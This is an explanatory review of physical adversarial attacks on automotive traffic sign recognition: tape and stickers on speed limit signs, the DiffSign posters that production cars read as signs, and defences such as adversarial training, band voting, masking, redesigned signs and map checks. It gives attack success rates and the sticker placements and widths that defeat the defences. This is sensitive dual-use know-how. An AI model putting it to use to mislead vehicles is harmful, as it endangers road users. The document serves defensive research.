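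McAfee informed Tesla in late September 2019 and Mobileye in early October, more than four months before it published the results. Neither announced plans to fix existing cars, though Mobileye said newer versions of its camera dealt with the problem. McAfee tested one 2020 car with the latest Mobileye camera and could not fool it, but describes this testing as very limited. Mobileye replied publicly that autonomous cars would rely on cameras together with other sources, such as crowdsourced maps (Fortune, 2020).

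InsideEVs reported that McAfee's early tests of Tesla's own later Autopilot had not shown the same fault. This is weak evidence that the system was robust, because according to McAfee the newest Teslas did not appear to read signs at all at the time.

Current Teslas do not use the 2016 camera, so the tape test is poor evidence about today's cameras. Tesla's cars do read signs again, since the 2023 Model 3 is on Wang and colleagues' list. Sign reading has also become more common, so a misread speed limit would now affect many more cars. Wang and colleagues found evidence of sign reading at 13 of the 15 best-selling brands in the US, and EU rules that began to apply in 2022 require new cars to have a speed assistant that warns drivers who exceed the limit.

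### A production system in front of a screen

Testing a sign recognition unit outside the car is cheaper than test drives and allows far more trials. For the bachelor's thesis *Einsatz von Hardware-in-the-loop Systemen zur Evaluation der IT-Sicherheit...*, written with the BSI, Jendrny placed a commercial unit in front of a screen. A computer displayed signs edited into pictures of roads, sent the unit a false speed signal so that it would operate as if in a moving car, and recorded its output from the data connection it would normally use. If the unit produced no output within two seconds, Jendrny counted the sign as misread.

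The commercial unit read 70 of 72 unaltered speed limit signs correctly, about the same as five research networks in the same test. Leaves partly covered signs that it got wrong, so an ordinary obstruction can make it fail.

Jendrny then altered the pixels that most affected the research networks' output. Some signs with only 1% of their pixels changed fooled every system in the test. Such pixels are often scattered, so they are hard to reproduce with a sticker. Jendrny also transferred some attacks to real signs and reports misclassifications there too.

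This method would suit the study of sticker placement well, because a program could show a production unit the same ordinary sticker in thousands of positions, sizes and rotations overnight, which no one could do by driving. The results would still need checking on a road, because a screen has its own brightness and pixel grid, and the sign in the picture doesn't get closer as a real sign does when a car approaches it.

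### Posters that look like logos or graffiti

The most successful recent attack on production cars uses posters placed near the road rather than stickers on signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, a method for producing pictures that resemble logos or street art but that a car reads as a traffic sign. The posters measure 60 by 60 centimetres. The researchers suggest that similar pictures could appear on billboards, on the backs of vehicles or on clothing.

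DiffSign uses a text-to-image generator. The text description keeps some features of a real sign and replaces others, such as the word "STOP" with a ghost. The method then repeatedly adjusts the generator's input. One part of its loss function rewards pictures that a detector classifies as the chosen sign. Another rewards pictures that match the replacement part of the description, which keeps the real sign's text from reappearing.

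Ma and colleagues tested two production cars from leading brands. They tried to make one show a 5 km/h limit and the other a "children crossing" warning, with the poster either directly in front of the car or to one side. The cars drove past it ten times in each scenario while someone in the back seat watched the displays. Between drives, the researchers moved the car away from the site so that the previous sign would not carry over to the next drive. The false sign appeared in 97% of the drives.

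This is far above the 6.7% in Wang and colleagues' tests, but DiffSign has three advantages over a small sticker on a real speed limit sign: it needs only one brief success, it can use the whole poster, and there is no real sign underneath to give the car evidence for the right answer. The high rate shows that patterns computed on research models can transfer to production cars, which the parking roof results alone might have cast doubt on.

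It is less clear whether people would notice the posters. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a picture of a genuine sign. But only 41% thought the DiffSign picture was likely to appear in daily life.

In a related experiment, Ma and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the description of a stop sign. The table shows how often people and a detector still recognised the result as a stop sign.

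| Feature removed | People | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 19% | 82% |
| Colour | 28% | 69% |
| Shape | 35% | 62% |

People depended most on the word, while the detector's recognition dropped most when the octagon was missing. This may be another reason why stickers over the lettering of a stop sign often fail to fool a network. It explains less well why networks misread Volkswagen's yield sign, whose shape was still visible. However, the pictures were computed to fool this detector, so the table may partly reflect how easily the method could make up for each missing feature.

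Briefly fooling a car's sign recognition does not always change how the car drives. In a driving simulator, the DiffSign stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while a false stop sign from SIB never did. The car recognised SIB's sign only at short range, too late to affect its decision. The production tests checked only what the cars displayed, so they do not show whether either car would have braked.

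### Current cars and the accident record

No published test from 2026 appears to have used a stickered sign on a production car or a robotaxi. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes the closest test, in which researchers drove a test vehicle with a front camera towards a printed, altered stop sign from 50 metres away. The sign fooled the vehicle's detector at 25 and 20 metres. The whole sign was altered, and the detector was the researchers' own, so the result is weak evidence of how a production car would respond to a stickered sign. The year's tests with printed bars on a real speed limit sign used photographs and research networks.

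The gap in testing is even bigger for driving systems built on vision-language models. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls their robustness to physical patches a major concern, and names research systems such as Dolphins and OmniDrive that explain their driving decisions in words. Because these models can read, an attacker may not need to disguise the attack. In Gadget Review's *Researchers Show Self-Driving Cars Can Be Tricked by a Simple Printed Sign*, Luis Burbano, a doctoral student at UC Santa Cruz, says that his group's attack on such models works in the physical world. The attack uses printed signs with their own text, not stickers on traffic signs.

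A misreading by the model may also have no effect on how the car drives. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians wore T-shirts printed with a pattern that a car's model misread as a stop sign. In several tests, the model often detected a stop sign but the car did not stop. The researchers leave the reason for future work.

There also appears to be no documented road accident in which a sticker on a sign misled a car. Sign recognition does fail in everyday use, and Menon (2026), in *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*, warns drivers that it may not work when something covers the sign or the sensor. But in most cars a misread limit only puts a wrong number on the dashboard, and a driver who notices it has little reason to look for a sticker or report one.

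The lack of known accidents is decent evidence that stickers do not often cause serious crashes, because a pattern of cars speeding up or braking at the same sign would probably attract attention. It is much weaker evidence about rare accidents, since an investigator would have to know how the car had read the sign and then suspect a sticker that might have been there for months. It is also weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do, since perhaps nobody has tried.

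Car makers could provide the first real estimate of how often ordinary stickers mislead cars on the road. A car that checks the signs it reads against a map can record every disagreement, along with a picture of the sign. The maker would then need to publish how often those pictures showed a sticker and how often stickered signs caused no disagreement.

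## Defences and how well they hold against stickers

The patches did not affect most of the cars on the parking roof, but nobody outside the companies knows what protected those cars. Published defences are easier to judge because researchers report how they work and what their drawbacks are, but their results are mixed. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, describe a leading filter against patches on everyday photographs. When other researchers designed an attack specifically against it, accuracy fell to 14%. Attacks designed for an undefended network are therefore a weak test of a defence.

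A defence against stickers has to prevent a computed pattern from misleading the recognition system, and it has to let the system recognise a sign that a sticker partly covers. Several published defences address only the computed pattern.

### Training on stickered signs

The obvious remedy is to show the network stickered signs during training. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, tried this on GTSRB. In the simple version, they pasted squares of random colours in random places. In adversarial training, a program computes new patches against the network as it learns, so the network keeps practising on its own current weaknesses. The training looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

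$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{M,\,s} L\big(f((1-M)\odot x+M\odot s;\,w),\,y\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x;w),\,y)\big]$$

The left part is the loss on signs with the most harmful patch. The mask $M$ sets the patch's position, and $s$ sets its colours. The right part is the loss on clean signs, which make up half of each batch. Finding the worst position exactly would take too long, so the program starts the patch in a random spot. After each change to the colours, it tries moving the patch two pixels and keeps the move if the loss rises.

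The patches measured 8 by 8 pixels on 32-by-32 images, about 6% of the picture. The attacker had full access to the trained network and 33 attempts per image, and one success was enough. The table shows the share of images that each network got wrong.

| Patches used in training | Clean signs | Patch in one fixed spot | Patch moved to do most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 12.5% | 98.8% |
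| Random colours, random positions | 2.0% | 6.7% | 79.9% |
| Computed, one fixed position | 2.1% | 3.0% | 93.9% |
| Computed, random positions | 2.1% | 3.4% | 16.4% |
| Computed, positions chosen to do harm | 2.4% | 3.1% | 10.4% |

Training with computed patches in a single position protected the network almost only in that position. Varying the position during training produced most of the gain, and choosing harmful positions added another six points of improvement. None of these methods reduced accuracy on clean signs.

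Random squares seem to fail against the attacks in the table, all of which used computed patches. Ordinary stickers are a milder threat, and training with random squares might prepare a classifier for them reasonably well. Nobody seems to have trained a sign classifier on pictures of real club crests and band stickers and then tested it on others, though the experiment would take little effort.

The 10.4% applies only to patches outside the central 10 by 10 pixels of the image. Rao and colleagues kept patches out of that area because covering it hid too much of the image and lowered accuracy. Their network therefore learned to ignore misleading patterns near the edge of the image, but had little training on stickers over the symbol, where Volkswagen's ordinary stickers impaired recognition most.

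A defence can also look stronger than it is when it is tested against a weak attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of everyday objects, a network trained with randomly placed patches got 16% of the images wrong when the attacker adjusted each patch 10 times, and 57% when the attacker made 1,000 adjustments.

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) let the training patch go anywhere, including the centre. Their program slides a plain grey rectangle over the image to find the position that does the most harm, then computes a pattern to fill it. When they trained LISA-CNN this way and attacked it with simulated RP2 stickers on 40 stop signs, it read over 90% of them correctly. With the usual form of adversarial training, which prepares a network for faint changes across the whole image, it read less than 50% correctly.

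This protection lowered accuracy on clean signs of all types from 98.7% to about 95%, so the network made nearly four times as many mistakes on them. For a car that passes hundreds of clean signs for every stickered one, those extra mistakes could outweigh the protection.

A stop sign is also a fairly easy case, since its word and outline both stay recognisable under a small sticker. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) gives a harder test of the same training method, using seven signs that differ mainly in their symbols, such as "no overtaking" and "road works", and four stickers that together cover about 5% of the image. The attack did poorly with the stickers in the positions that the RP2 group had published for stop signs, but accuracy fell to 67.5% when a program chose the positions for each image.

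### A vote among narrow bands

Results like these hold only until somebody finds a stronger attack. A certified defence instead proves that, for a given image, no patch up to a stated size can change the answer, whatever the patch's colours. Levine and Feizi's method, derandomised smoothing, bases this proof on a vote among predictions made from different parts of the image.

1. The program blanks out the whole image except for one vertical band, $s$ pixels wide.
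2. The classifier names the sign from that band alone, or abstains if the band tells it too little.
3. The program repeats this for every starting column. A band that runs off the right edge continues at the left, so an image $w$ pixels wide gives $w$ overlapping bands.
4. The class with the most votes wins.

A sticker can influence only the bands that touch it. Suppose the bands are 4 pixels wide and a sticker 3 pixels wide covers columns 10 to 12. Only the bands that start in columns 7 to 12 touch it. In general, a sticker $m$ pixels wide touches at most $m+s-1$ bands of width $s$, which is six in this example.

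At worst, the attacker takes all six votes from the leading class and hands them to the runner-up. The leader loses six and the rival gains six, so the lead shrinks by 12. The answer is therefore safe if

$$n_{\text{first}}-n_{\text{second}}>2(m+s-1)$$

where $n$ counts votes on the clean image. With 32 bands, $s=4$ and $m=3$, the lead has to be above 12. If two classes share all 32 votes, 23 to 9 is enough, because the worst sticker turns it into 17 to 15. A result of 22 to 10 could become a tie at 16, which the program settles by class number, so the sticker might win.

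The rule also applies to a sign that may already have a sticker on it. If a car's software finds a lead above 12, no single sticker of that width has changed the winner.

A wider sticker requires a bigger lead. The table uses the same 32 bands of 4 pixels and assumes that the sign is 60 centimetres wide and fills the image.

| Sticker width in the image | Width on the sign | Bands touched | Lead must exceed | Votes needed if two classes share all 32 |
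|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels | 6 cm | 6 | 12 | 23 |
| 5 pixels | 9 cm | 8 | 16 | 25 |
| 8 pixels | 15 cm | 11 | 22 | 28 |
| 12 pixels | 23 cm | 15 | 30 | 32 |

At 13 pixels the lead would have to exceed 32, which is more votes than there are.

Only the sticker's width counts, so rotation matters a great deal. A strip 2 pixels wide and 16 tall touches 5 bands. Turned on its side, it covers the same area of the sign but touches 19 bands and would need a lead above 38.

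Several stickers weaken the guarantee for the same reason. If $k$ stickers are far enough apart to touch separate bands, the lead must exceed $2k(m+s-1)$. Three stickers, each 3 pixels square, would require a lead above 36, which is larger than any vote can produce, so the guarantee could not cover them. One sticker 5 pixels square covers almost the same area but requires only a lead above 16.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on everyday photographs. On CIFAR-10, with 4-pixel bands and 5-by-5-pixel patches, it guaranteed the right answer for 57.6% of the images. It classified 83.8% of clean images correctly, which would be poor for a sign classifier. On larger photographs with 1,000 classes, the guarantee covered only 13.9% of the images.

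This vote works poorly for speed limit signs. If the "3" on a 30 km/h sign is 8 pixels wide, only 11 bands touch it, and the other bands look much the same on an 80 km/h sign. If the other bands abstain or split evenly, the lead cannot exceed 11 votes, so the method cannot rule out that even the 3-pixel sticker changes the result.

### Covering the sticker with a mask

Saxena and colleagues tested PatchCleanser, a defence with a different guarantee, on GTSRB. It places 36 square masks on a grid, with enough overlap that at least one fully covers any patch of 5 by 5 pixels. These masks are the blank squares that showed how much more recognition suffers when the centre is covered than when the edge is.

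The program tests a clean image with every mask and every pair of masks, 666 combinations. If the classifier is right every time, the guarantee holds for that image. When somebody adds a sticker, one of the masks hides it completely, and with that mask in place the classifier gives the right answer wherever the second mask goes. A different mask may leave the sticker visible and produce a wrong answer. Adding the mask that hides the sticker then changes the answer back to the right one, and the program discards the wrong answer because it changed.

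The method is weak when a mask covers the digits. With ordinary training, it could not guarantee a correct result for any of the 651 speed limit images in the test. The researchers then trained the networks on masked images, with extra masks near the middle. The table shows the effect on a ResNet-50.

| Training and defence | Clean signs read correctly | Read correctly with a computed patch | Guaranteed |
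|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | 99.2% | 76.6% | none |
| Ordinary training, masks | 96.1% | 74.6% | 4.8% |
| Masked training, no defence | 97.9% | 80.7% | none |
| Masked training, masks | 93.7% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

The defence did slightly more harm than good without the special training. Adding the training raised the guarantee to 60%, and the full defence lowered accuracy on clean signs by 5.5 points. All the patches were digital, and the researchers computed those behind the 85.7% figure against the undefended network, so that figure applies to an attacker who does not know about the masks. For an attacker who does, 60% is the safer figure.

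The guarantee covers one patch of about 2.4% of the image. It doesn't cover a larger sticker, or two stickers too far apart for a single mask. According to *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021), an earlier method, *PatchGuard*, gives no protection against a patch even slightly bigger than the planned size. The vote among bands fails more gradually, since a wider sticker only raises the lead the winning class needs. But the stickers in Volkswagen's road test covered far more of the sign, often in several pieces, and neither the masks nor the bands come close to guaranteeing anything against those.

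### Signs that are easier to vote on

If narrow bands of a sign carry too little information, road authorities could in principle print signs that carry more. *RED* (Robust Environmental Design; Yang, 2024) gives each type of sign its own background, a grid of coloured squares. A program adjusts the colours and the classifier together until small pieces of the sign are enough to identify it. The car then classifies each piece and takes the most common result, much as in derandomised smoothing.

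The grid helped the classifier recognise signs from small pieces of the image. With 20% of the image visible, it recognised 71% of ordinary German signs and 98% of German signs with a background of 3 by 3 squares. For American signs, the figures were 65% and 99%.

The next table compares ordinary and redesigned signs under attack, using the same kind of vote in every column. Yang printed four signs each for LISA and GTSRB. Each set had a stop sign, two speed limits and one other sign, which was an arrow for LISA and a truck warning for GTSRB. The signs were printed on boards of 16 by 18 inches (41 by 46 centimetres), and Yang photographed each about 50 times in varied weather and light.

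| Attack | LISA, ordinary | LISA, redesigned | LISA, printed | GTSRB, ordinary | GTSRB, redesigned | GTSRB, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2-style stickers | 88% | 99% | 99% | 75% | 99% | 99% |
| One patch, 10% | 75% | 99% | 99% | 91% | 99% | 98% |
| Several patches, 10% | 63% | 99% | 98% | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| One patch, 30% | 63% | 94% | 95% | 87% | 99% | 99% |
| Several patches, 30% | 59% | 93% | 95% | 85% | 93% | 94% |

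On ordinary signs, splitting a 10% patch into several pieces caused a further drop of 8 to 12 points, as expected from how the votes are counted. The redesigned signs showed almost no drop, even with 30% of the sign covered.

These are the best results of any defence tested on signs, but some details are reasons for caution. On ordinary American signs, the vote was right 82% of the time without stickers and 88% with them. Stickers should not improve accuracy, so the attack may have been weak against this defence. The paper also gives two different figures, 84% and 96%, for the same vote on clean German signs. Yang reports accuracy under particular attacks but gives no guarantee. Yang also describes printing the signs but not the patches, so the attacks on the printed signs were probably edits to the photographs.

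*Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* changed only the shapes and colours of the symbols, a gentler change than Yang's coloured chessboard. It also tested whether people could recognise the new signs, whereas Yang did not test whether drivers could read a speed limit on the chessboard. The 108 participants whose answers counted recognised 93% of the redesigned signs and 94% of the old ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The new symbols raised the model's accuracy under the four-sticker attack from 67.5% to 83.9%, and its accuracy on clean signs from 95.8% to 97.1%. New colours helped more than new shapes. The test used computer-generated images of only seven signs.

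The obstacle to a new sign standard is replacing the old signs. Until every one is replaced, cars have to read both designs, and the old signs give no extra protection. A new standard would also not protect against a complete picture of a different sign, since an attacker can copy the new background too.

### Checks elsewhere in the car

The remaining defences accept that the classifier will sometimes be wrong and try to catch the error afterwards.

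Cars can compare readings from many frames. Suppose a sticker fools the classifier in 30% of frames, independently of each other. A majority vote over 11 frames is then wrong only about 8% of the time. If the sticker works in 70% of frames, the same vote is wrong 92% of the time. Voting therefore suppresses weak attacks and makes strong ones more reliable. In Volkswagen's test drives with a well-placed ordinary sticker, the networks read the 30 km/h sign correctly in fewer than 1% of frames, so no way of counting frames would have corrected the error. Ma and colleagues' false stop sign fooled some detectors just as consistently. Faster R-CNN detected it as a stop sign in every frame from 30 metres inwards, while YOLO v4 did so in 17% of frames at 25 to 30 metres and in every frame below 10 metres. A frame check might have delayed YOLO v4's error, but not Faster R-CNN's. In cars with spatial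 memorisation, the outcome also depends on which reading the car stores.

More elaborate checks look for disagreement between cameras or models. *AD$^2$* (2026) trains a detector to notice inconsistencies between overlapping cameras or successive moments. Comparing cameras makes sense against someone who tampers with one camera's picture, but a sticker is physically on the sign, so every camera records it from every position. Comparing successive moments has a better chance of detecting a sticker if it starts to work only at close range and the reading suddenly changes.

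*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* compares the boxes from an object detector with the outlines from a segmentation model, which marks the exact pixels of each object. A pattern computed to fool one model may not affect the other, so the boxes and outlines may not match. A sticker over a digit is less likely to cause a mismatch, because both models can still find the sign in the same place.

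Map data could help with this kind of error. If a car reads 80 on a street with a mapped limit of 30, the reading is suspect. But temporary limits at roadworks also differ from the map, and there the sign is right. A cautious rule would be to follow the lower of the two speeds, which would prevent the most dangerous misreadings but sometimes slow the car needlessly. It would not prevent a sticker from making a car drive too slowly on a fast road. A map check may be the most useful defence on this list, but there appears to be no published test of one against stickered signs.

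Patch-detection programs look for the sticker itself. Bunzel and Gelbing (2025), in *Adversarial Patch Robustness against Occlusion*, found that painting a plain block over a located patch neutralises it. This also takes less computing than filling the gap with generated image content, which can introduce objects that were never there. They worked with everyday photographs. On a sign, the block would remove a misleading pattern, but any digit under the sticker would stay hidden. The program also has to locate the sticker, and a strip of black tape on a black numeral has little to distinguish it from the numeral.

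Finally, the car can discard images that its classifier will probably misread. Atif, Zoppi and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested programs that do this. The programs caught a large share of the errors but also discarded some images that the classifier would have read correctly. The errors came from simulated camera failures, not stickers, and errors caused by stickers may be harder to catch. Etim's most successful leaf made LISA-CNN so confident in the wrong class that a simple confidence threshold would have let it through. Discarding an image also leaves the car without a reading of the sign, which is what a hiding attack aims for.

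### Audits, vehicle rules and clean signs

Even if makers combined several of these defences, an outsider would still want to know whether the result works. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023) sets out 50 requirements for an outside inspection, drawn up by the car parts supplier ZF, the BSI and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik.

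A ResNet-18 trained on GTSRB was tested against three of the requirements. One is acceptable performance in the worst conditions, for which the pass mark was set at 90% accuracy. The network failed in both conditions tested, reaching 79% in simulated heavy rain and 21% under a digital attack on the whole image. It passed the requirement to keep training and test images separate.

The network also met a requirement that auditors can explain its decisions. Heat maps of 60 images per class showed that the network relied mostly on the centre of the picture, where the symbol is. That is sensible on a clean sign, but it is also why a sticker in the centre does so much damage, so a network could pass this check and still fail badly with one sticker.

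Alagarswamy and colleagues did not test signs with stickers, though they write that physical attacks are the larger threat and more important to test. Their worst-case requirement could easily include stickers. The auditors would have to set the number and size of the stickers and, most importantly, decide whether the pass mark applies to random placements or to the worst one. Volkswagen's results suggest that the same network could pass with random placements and fail with the worst one.

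Alagarswamy and colleagues found that the vehicle rules and standards of the time, including UN Regulation 155 on cyber security and ISO 26262 on functional safety, did not cover weaknesses specific to AI. If they are right, neither document would have required a car maker to test stickered signs. Two more specific documents, ISO/PAS 8800 on AI safety in road vehicles and ISO/TS 5083 on automated driving, were still in preparation, and their final versions are the best starting point for the legal position today. BSI describes the audit project as a first step towards a technical guideline, and lists damaged and dirty signs among the conditions a reliable system must handle.

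Cleaning the sign is the only defence that works against every sticker and for every car. How much it helps depends on how long stickers stay up. At the inspection intervals in the Berlin district of Tempelhof-Schöneberg, a new sticker would stay up for an average of one week on a main road or one month on a side street before the next inspection, and then until a crew removed it.

Inspectors judge a sign by whether people can read it, so they may leave a mark as small as McAfee's strip of tape in place. Road authorities could instead prioritise signs on which a small mark matters most, above all speed limits, and treat any sticker on the digits as a fault. Records from cars of where signs and maps disagree could help them find signs to check.
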